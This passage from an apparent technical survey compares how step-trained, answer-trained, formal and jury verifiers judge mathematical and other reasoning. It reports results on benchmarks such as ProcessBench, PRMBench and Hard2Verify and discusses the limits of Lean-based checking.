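| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate contest) | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
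| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The last two results are weaker evidence, because training had pushed the generator towards proofs that this kind of verifier accepts. The expert grades are stronger evidence. The system fully solved 20 of the 24 contest problems, and its proofs of those problems passed all 64 checks. On the other four, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. A perfect score was therefore a good sign that a proof was correct on these contests, but 24 problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would get one.

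### Rubrics for problems with an answer

A rubric can also expose bad reasoning when the final answer is right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) targets unexplained jumps to the correct answer, which it calls miracle steps. The Llama solution that listed seven steps, carried out none of them and then gave 245 contains such a jump. The paper's reward model scores each solution against a problem-specific rubric and penalises these jumps.

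Training with this reward reduced miracle steps by 71%. It also outperformed training on final answers alone on four mathematics benchmarks, especially when the reasoning counted towards the score. It addresses false positives more directly than rewarding progress, which gives a lucky jump a high score. However, each problem needs its own rubric, and a rubric may miss faults that its designer did not anticipate.

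### What a formal check can settle

Formal languages have a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so software can check a step without judging how plausible it sounds. A solver such as Z3 works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Unless the software has a bug, an accepted step follows from its premises.

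*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a short logic problem. The premises are $A \to B$ (if it rains, the pitch floods), $B \to C$ (if the pitch floods, the match is off) and $A$ (it rains). The task is to derive $C$ (the match is off).

To check a step, the solver combines the premises the step cites with the negation of its conclusion. If these can't all be true together, the step is valid. The solver represents $A \to B$ as $\neg A \lor B$ ("not $A$, or $B$").

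| Step in prose | What the solver tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It rains, and rain floods the pitch, so the pitch floods. | $(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$ | Impossible, so the step is valid |
| The pitch floods, and rain floods the pitch, so the match is off. | $B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$ | Possible, so the step is invalid |

The match is off, but the second line cites the wrong premise. Nothing it cites rules out a flooded pitch with the match still on. The solver therefore rejects the step for its bad reasoning, even though its conclusion is true.

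### Solver verdicts as training labels

Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses such verdicts to train verifiers for reasoning in ordinary prose. Two small language models wrote formal solutions to logic problems and school word problems. Z3 labelled the logic steps, and Isabelle the word-problem steps. The final dataset had 40,000 steps, half of them wrong.

The verifiers learned from formal notation, but the researchers tested them on prose solutions. On ProcessBench, the chance that a verifier scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama. When the verifiers chose among seven solutions, their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose much less, from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen and from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama.

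These gains are over the same models without this training, so they show that training on formal labels helps a verifier judge reasoning written in prose, but not that formal labels are better than human ones. The training also made the Llama verifier too strict in at least one case. Its score for a step that harmlessly rounds 245/45 to 5.44 fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of prose proofs. A Claude model writes each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts the Lean version. Prose steps before the first one that Lean rejects count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The verifier trains on the prose alone. The dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

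Lean's rejections were much less informative than its acceptances. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of these, the mathematics was sound and only the Lean code was wrong.

The researchers therefore removed proofs whose first failure came from the formalisation, which helped, but some remained. In each of the two largest groups of supposedly mathematical errors, the judge considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Lean checks only the formal step, so a label for the prose can still be wrong.

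Even with these noisy labels, a four-billion-parameter verifier scored higher on four of five benchmarks than the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. It scored lower on ProcessBench (74.9 versus 83.0), whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. When choosing among 16 attempts at IMO-level problems, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice.

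This is a modest gain in selection, and Lean may not account for all of it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so some of the improvement may come from training on proofs instead of solutions with short answers.

Formal verdicts can also serve directly as the reward for training a generator. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses them this way for logic proofs written in natural language.

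### Translating prose one step at a time

A system can also translate a finished prose solution and check each step before accepting it. Candidate E in the duck problem contains the step "7 eggs used, so 8 eggs are left". The translation goes as follows:

1. Find the facts that the step depends on. Here, the ducks lay 16 eggs and Janet uses 7.
2. Write the facts and the claim in symbols: given $e = 16$, $u = 7$ and $l = e - u$, show that $l = 8$.
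3. Run the check. The software finds that $l = 9$ and rejects the step.

To catch candidate A, whose arithmetic is consistent, the translation must also include the condition from the problem that Janet bakes with four eggs.

*Safe* (2025) translates each step into Lean 4 and has an automated prover try to prove it. It then assigns the step one of four states, rather than pass or fail. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses a simpler formal language that stays close to ordinary mathematical writing. Its system, MATH-VF, identifies the earlier statements that each conclusion depends on, usually no more than four. A language model then judges the conclusion with help from Z3 and the algebra program SymPy.

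MATH-VF was 92–96% accurate at judging whether solutions to MATH-500 problems contained errors, depending on which model generated the solutions. The same kind of step-by-step judgment without tools was 88–91% accurate, and translating whole solutions into Coq was 2–7% accurate. Rejecting every solution would probably have been more accurate than translating them into Coq, so most attempts at full translation must have failed to produce a usable verdict.

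The simpler language makes translation practical, but the verdict is no longer certain because a language model decides what to send to the tools and how to interpret the results, and it can make mistakes even when the tools compute correctly. On ProcessBench, MATH-VF had an average F1 of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter step-trained verifier. However, MATH-VF needed no training and scored slightly higher on OlympiadBench.

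### When the translation differs from the prose

A formal check applies only to the translation, which may not mean the same as the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of code that misstates Fermat's Last Theorem as $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \geq 3$. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

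People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A translation that is easier to prove than the original is more dangerous. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is true there. If the translator uses natural numbers where the prose needs integers, Lean can accept a wrong step.

Sometimes the code does not cover the main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume so.

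*LeanSide* (2026) measures such problems by having experts judge separately whether the Lean code preserves the student's step and whether the system's verdict on that step is right. Of the 137 student proofs the experts reviewed, 56 were correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. Even a perfect step checker would approve every step in those 24, so a system must also check that the proof reaches its conclusion.

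Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, which can be a big job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter for understanding the formal statement. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

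Much everyday reasoning is even harder to formalise because it depends on facts about the world. If a formal translation includes the false premise that Supreme Court justices serve nine-month terms, the argument is unsound even if every later step is valid.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

By late 2026, formal checking could handle AI proofs far too long for people to grade. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that it had no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

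A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

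This case was unusually well suited to formal checking. The proof was written in Lean from the start, so nobody had to translate 17 million lines of reasoning from prose, and the only statement that had to match its informal meaning was already in Mathlib. However, the check does not explain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain the proof's new ideas, and any prose explanation will need to be checked separately.

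## Testing whether a verifier judges reasoning

Lean and similar software can check only reasoning written in a formal language. For prose, people have to rely on a verifier, so they need to know whether it judges the reasoning or only predicts whether the final answer is right. To test a verifier, researchers may have it choose the best of n solutions (best-of-n selection) and count how often the chosen solution's final answer is right, or they may give it solutions that experts have marked and count how often it finds the error.

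The two tests can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared two verifiers with 72 billion parameters, one step-trained and one that gives a single score to a whole solution. When choosing among eight solutions, the step-trained verifier averaged 69.3% right answers and the other averaged 68.9%. On ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step, the step-trained verifier scored 78.3 and the other scored 38.9.

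### Why best-of-n flatters lenient verifiers

Best-of-n accuracy counts any solution with a correct final answer as a success, even if the reasoning is wrong. In the duck problem, candidate D (sound) and candidate E (two slips that cancel) count the same, so this metric doesn't penalize a verifier for missing E's slips.

A stricter verifier can even score lower on best-of-n. Suppose another candidate correctly finds that 9 eggs are left, then writes 9 × 2 = 19. It has only one wrong step, while E has two, so a verifier that judges the steps could reasonably prefer it. That choice would count as a failure in best-of-n because the final answer is wrong. Even a perfect judge of soundness can return fewer right answers than a perfect answer-checker, as in the earlier example with eight candidates.

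The bias should be small on GSM8K and much larger on olympiad problems, where a far larger share of right answers come from flawed reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara's rationale accuracy avoids the bias by requiring valid reasoning as well as a right answer, but someone has to judge the reasoning in every candidate.

### Errors behind right answers

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right final answer and at least one wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often open step-trained verifiers found the first wrong step in these solutions. The last column of the table below pools all the cases.

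| Verifier | GSM8K (7 cases) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.6% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 42.9% | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 28.6% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
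| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 42.9% | 36.2% | 12.4% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 16.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.3% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.0% | 18.1% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 14.3% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Only the top two verifiers, which Zhang and colleagues built and released, caught more than half. The GSM8K scores are almost uninformative because they cover only seven solutions, so each one moves a score by 14 points. Zhang and colleagues' own averages still give those seven as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, which raises Skywork-PRM-7B from 16.5% to 27.8%. A verifier can miss an error either by accepting the solution or by flagging the wrong step.

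Zhang and colleagues then looked at which step each verifier scored lowest. When step scores are multiplied, the lowest score largely decides whether a solution is chosen. For four verifiers (Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM), the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions. If it were equally likely to fall on any step, the figure for an eight-step solution would be 12.5%. The final step usually contains the answer, so these verifiers were largely checking answers, even though they were trained to score steps.

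Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers tuning their verifiers for best-of-n, but the training labels could produce it without any tuning. Math-Shepherd learned from sampled continuations and EurusPRM from final answers, so both learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The chance of a right answer is lowest after a wrong one has been written.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

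One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the rule $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. The rule is false because at $\theta = 30^\circ$ the left side is positive and the right side is negative. The experts marked this step as the first error. A verifier gets credit only for identifying that exact step, so flagging the next step, which builds on it, counts as a miss. If a solution has no error, the verifier has to report that there is none.

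The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so it stays low if either is low. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of correct solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. The ordinary average of the two is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7. OpenAI's o1-mini accepted 91.7% of correct solutions and found the error in 74.8% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 82.4.

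Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labeled each solution in *ProcessBench*, with the reference solution in front of them. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The first three agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of all solutions on which the experts never reached agreement. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the hardest cases, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on unfiltered solutions. *ProcessBench* warns that some error locations may still be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems.

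In the first ProcessBench tests in December 2024, open step-trained verifiers scored at most 42.1, while o1-mini scored 87.9. By 2026, a critic with only four billion parameters had reached 85.2 through training on final answers. ProcessBench can still be used to identify poor verifiers, but it is no longer much use for ranking the best ones because their scores are so high and its labels are so uncertain.

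### Planted errors in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find out which kinds of error verifiers miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a particular fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, and covers nine categories of error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

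Its main score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an early "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on a subset of only 394 problems. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter step-trained verifier scored 68.2, and Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, which is worse than guessing. These figures are from early 2025, so they don't show what current frontier models can do. The best of the small verifiers that Lee, Hong and Lee trained in 2026 has four billion parameters and scored 60.7.

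Many of the verifiers accepted nearly everything. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. In one category, every solution is a correct alternative, so accepting everything earns a high score. Most verifiers scored above 90 there.

Some of the other categories do not measure soundness. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter verifier scored 50.4 at spotting redundant steps, about the same as guessing. But a redundant step such as "sixteen is an even number" can be true, and training a verifier to mark wrong steps does not teach it to reject true ones. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. GPT-4o's edits could be easier to notice because they break the flow of the solution, or harder because they are meant to deceive.

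Song and colleagues also used seven of the verifiers to pick the best of eight solutions by QwQ, a reasoning model. Math-Shepherd came second in this best-of-8 test, although it had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Seven verifiers are too few to prove that choosing answers and finding errors are unrelated skills. However, best-of-8 barely separated verifiers that differed greatly at finding errors. Their best-of-8 results ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5.

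### Hard2Verify

Both of these benchmarks use solutions from models that are now weak. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 200 olympiad solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems such as proofs, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench, so a verifier can rarely succeed just by recognising the right answer.

Pandit and colleagues set three tasks: judge every step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. Each score is again the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect items.

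| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Verifiers score highest when judging whole solutions because they can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still get credit. On the first-error task, the score for Qwen's verifier fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama's fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

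The weaker verifiers failed by marking almost every step correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The human graders rejected the step, but an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it. Solutions with right answers often contain unjustified steps like this, and a verifier that detects only bad arithmetic will miss them.

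Pandit and colleagues also report that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps, and take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low standard, because a verifier that accepts every step without checking it agrees with the graders on exactly the steps the generator got right, and so matches the generator's success rate.

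### Scores in 2026 and the effect of the prompt

The top score on Hard2Verify hardly changed with the next generation of models. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the original instructions for judging every step. It scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With only 200 solutions, the margin of error on each score is about three points either way. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 may do better.

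Under Wang and colleagues' more elaborate instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was 14 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the original test. Gemini probably did not get that much worse at checking proofs. The new prompt may have made some models too cautious by telling them to report only specific, well-supported faults.

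Other results confirm that the prompt's wording matters. When Pandit and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label every step and took the first error from those labels, its first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a prompt that improved every tested model on ProcessBench but did not transfer well to Hard2Verify. Because a benchmark score depends on both the model and the prompt, small gaps between models tested with different prompts mean little.

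Several judges together can find more errors than one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b read each solution separately and then debate their findings. This scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy, and cost less than a sixth as much as one pass by Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from pooling the errors that different copies had found, and combining their lists without a debate did nearly as well. Majority voting did much worse because the copies seldom flagged the same step, and voting discards any error that only one copy finds.

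### Errors in research mathematics

Tests on research papers are harder still. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, with 109 known errors in total. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight readings of each paper. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never found or never mentioned, so the test cannot show how often a verifier raises a false alarm.

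A second test covers that gap with 16 AI-written proofs that expert referees had reviewed. The referees recorded and explained 24 errors, and the verifier must locate each error and correctly explain why it is wrong. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly, and 66% when it first rewrote each proof as short, self-contained parts and checked each part separately. In both cases, about three-quarters of its objections were valid.

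The gap between 54% and 66% is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and matched the objections against it, so both the list and the scoring depend on the same model. Still, the test measures something close to what a user wants to know about a verifier, and even the better method missed about a third of the errors.

### Long reasoning chains

Most of these benchmarks consist of short, finished solutions, which average five to nine steps in ProcessBench and about nine in Hard2Verify. Wang and colleagues used the open model Nemotron 3 Super to generate 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition, and these averaged about 13,000 tokens and 154 steps.

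A verifier that works well on short solutions can fail on long ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, a sound seven-step solution passes 93% of the time, but a sound 154-step one passes only 21%.

DeltaBench, a set of long solutions that He and colleagues had people annotate, is closer to current practice. On it, Wang and colleagues' three-model jury scored 61.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, compared with 50 for marking steps at random. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels, since people also find it hard to say what counts as an error in exploratory reasoning.

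On the AIME solutions, a jury of four other open models flagged a fault in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer. It also flagged 505 of the 1,536 with a right answer, or about a third. Nobody checked those 505 by hand, so each could be a false positive (a right answer reached by faulty reasoning), contain a slip that the model later corrected, or be a sound solution that the jury flagged by mistake.

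Wang and colleagues tested the jury's explanations indirectly by having Nemotron retry the problem behind each of the 877 flagged solutions. It got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the faults, and 76.2% when also given the jury's description of each fault and how serious it was. The descriptions evidently contained useful information, but this test again measures only whether final answers are correct.

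### Outside mathematics

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee and colleagues compared four types of verifier under the same conditions. Two output only scores, one answer-trained and one step-trained. The other two were generative and wrote a critique before judging, one assessing the whole solution and the other each step. For mathematics, they trained all four on PRM800K. For other fields, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health.

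The mathematics results agreed with earlier work. The step-trained verifier beat the answer-trained one, and both generative verifiers did better than either. Across the 14 subjects, the ordinary step-trained verifier only matched the answer-trained one. The generative verifier that judged each step did poorly, while the one that judged whole solutions was the best overall. It remained the best when the researchers changed the model that wrote the solutions.

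Lee and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is length, because each extra step is another chance to reject a good solution by mistake. They prove that, for a solution of $T$ steps, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-trained verifier's score is at least

$$(\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ reflects the error at each step and $\gamma$ allows for errors that partly cancel. For answer-trained verifiers they prove an upper bound that does not depend on length. But that proof assumes that the random part of the verifier's error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, which is much of what needs showing.

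The measurements support this explanation for only one type of verifier, the generative verifier that judged each step. Its gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the ordinary step-trained verifier, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

The other explanation is noise in the step labels. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but a Llama model labelled those for the 14 subjects. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the PRM800K labels, the ordinary step-trained verifier got much worse. The generative one was more robust, but it was trained mostly on shorter solutions than those in the test. This was because the researchers kept a training critique only if it matched every step label up to the first error, which removed many long solutions.

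When the subject changed, the labels also changed from human to model-generated, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. Step-trained verifiers might keep their lead in law or medicine if experts labelled the steps. The comparison also rests on final answers to multiple-choice questions, which make lenient verifiers look better than they are. It can help in choosing a verifier to pick the right option, but it doesn't show which verifier recognises a bad legal argument.

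Step labels can still be useful outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025) trained a verifier on synthetic step-labeled data from many subjects and found that it improved answer selection across them. The paper set out to improve on verifiers trained only on mathematics. Its result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, who used mostly the same training data but added answer-trained verifiers to the comparison. *VersaPRM* left harder, open-ended problems for future work.

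*SAPO* (2026) rejects best-of-n as an unreliable test of step-trained verifiers for programming. It instead tests them on 1,499 solutions in which GPT-4o marked the first wrong step, so a verifier could score well by making the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

There is less evidence on verifiers for agents that use tools, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The critic trained only on final outcomes improved much less at finding agents' errors than at finding mathematical errors. An agent that gives up early makes few wrong moves, so a test of step judgments also needs to check whether the agent completed the task.
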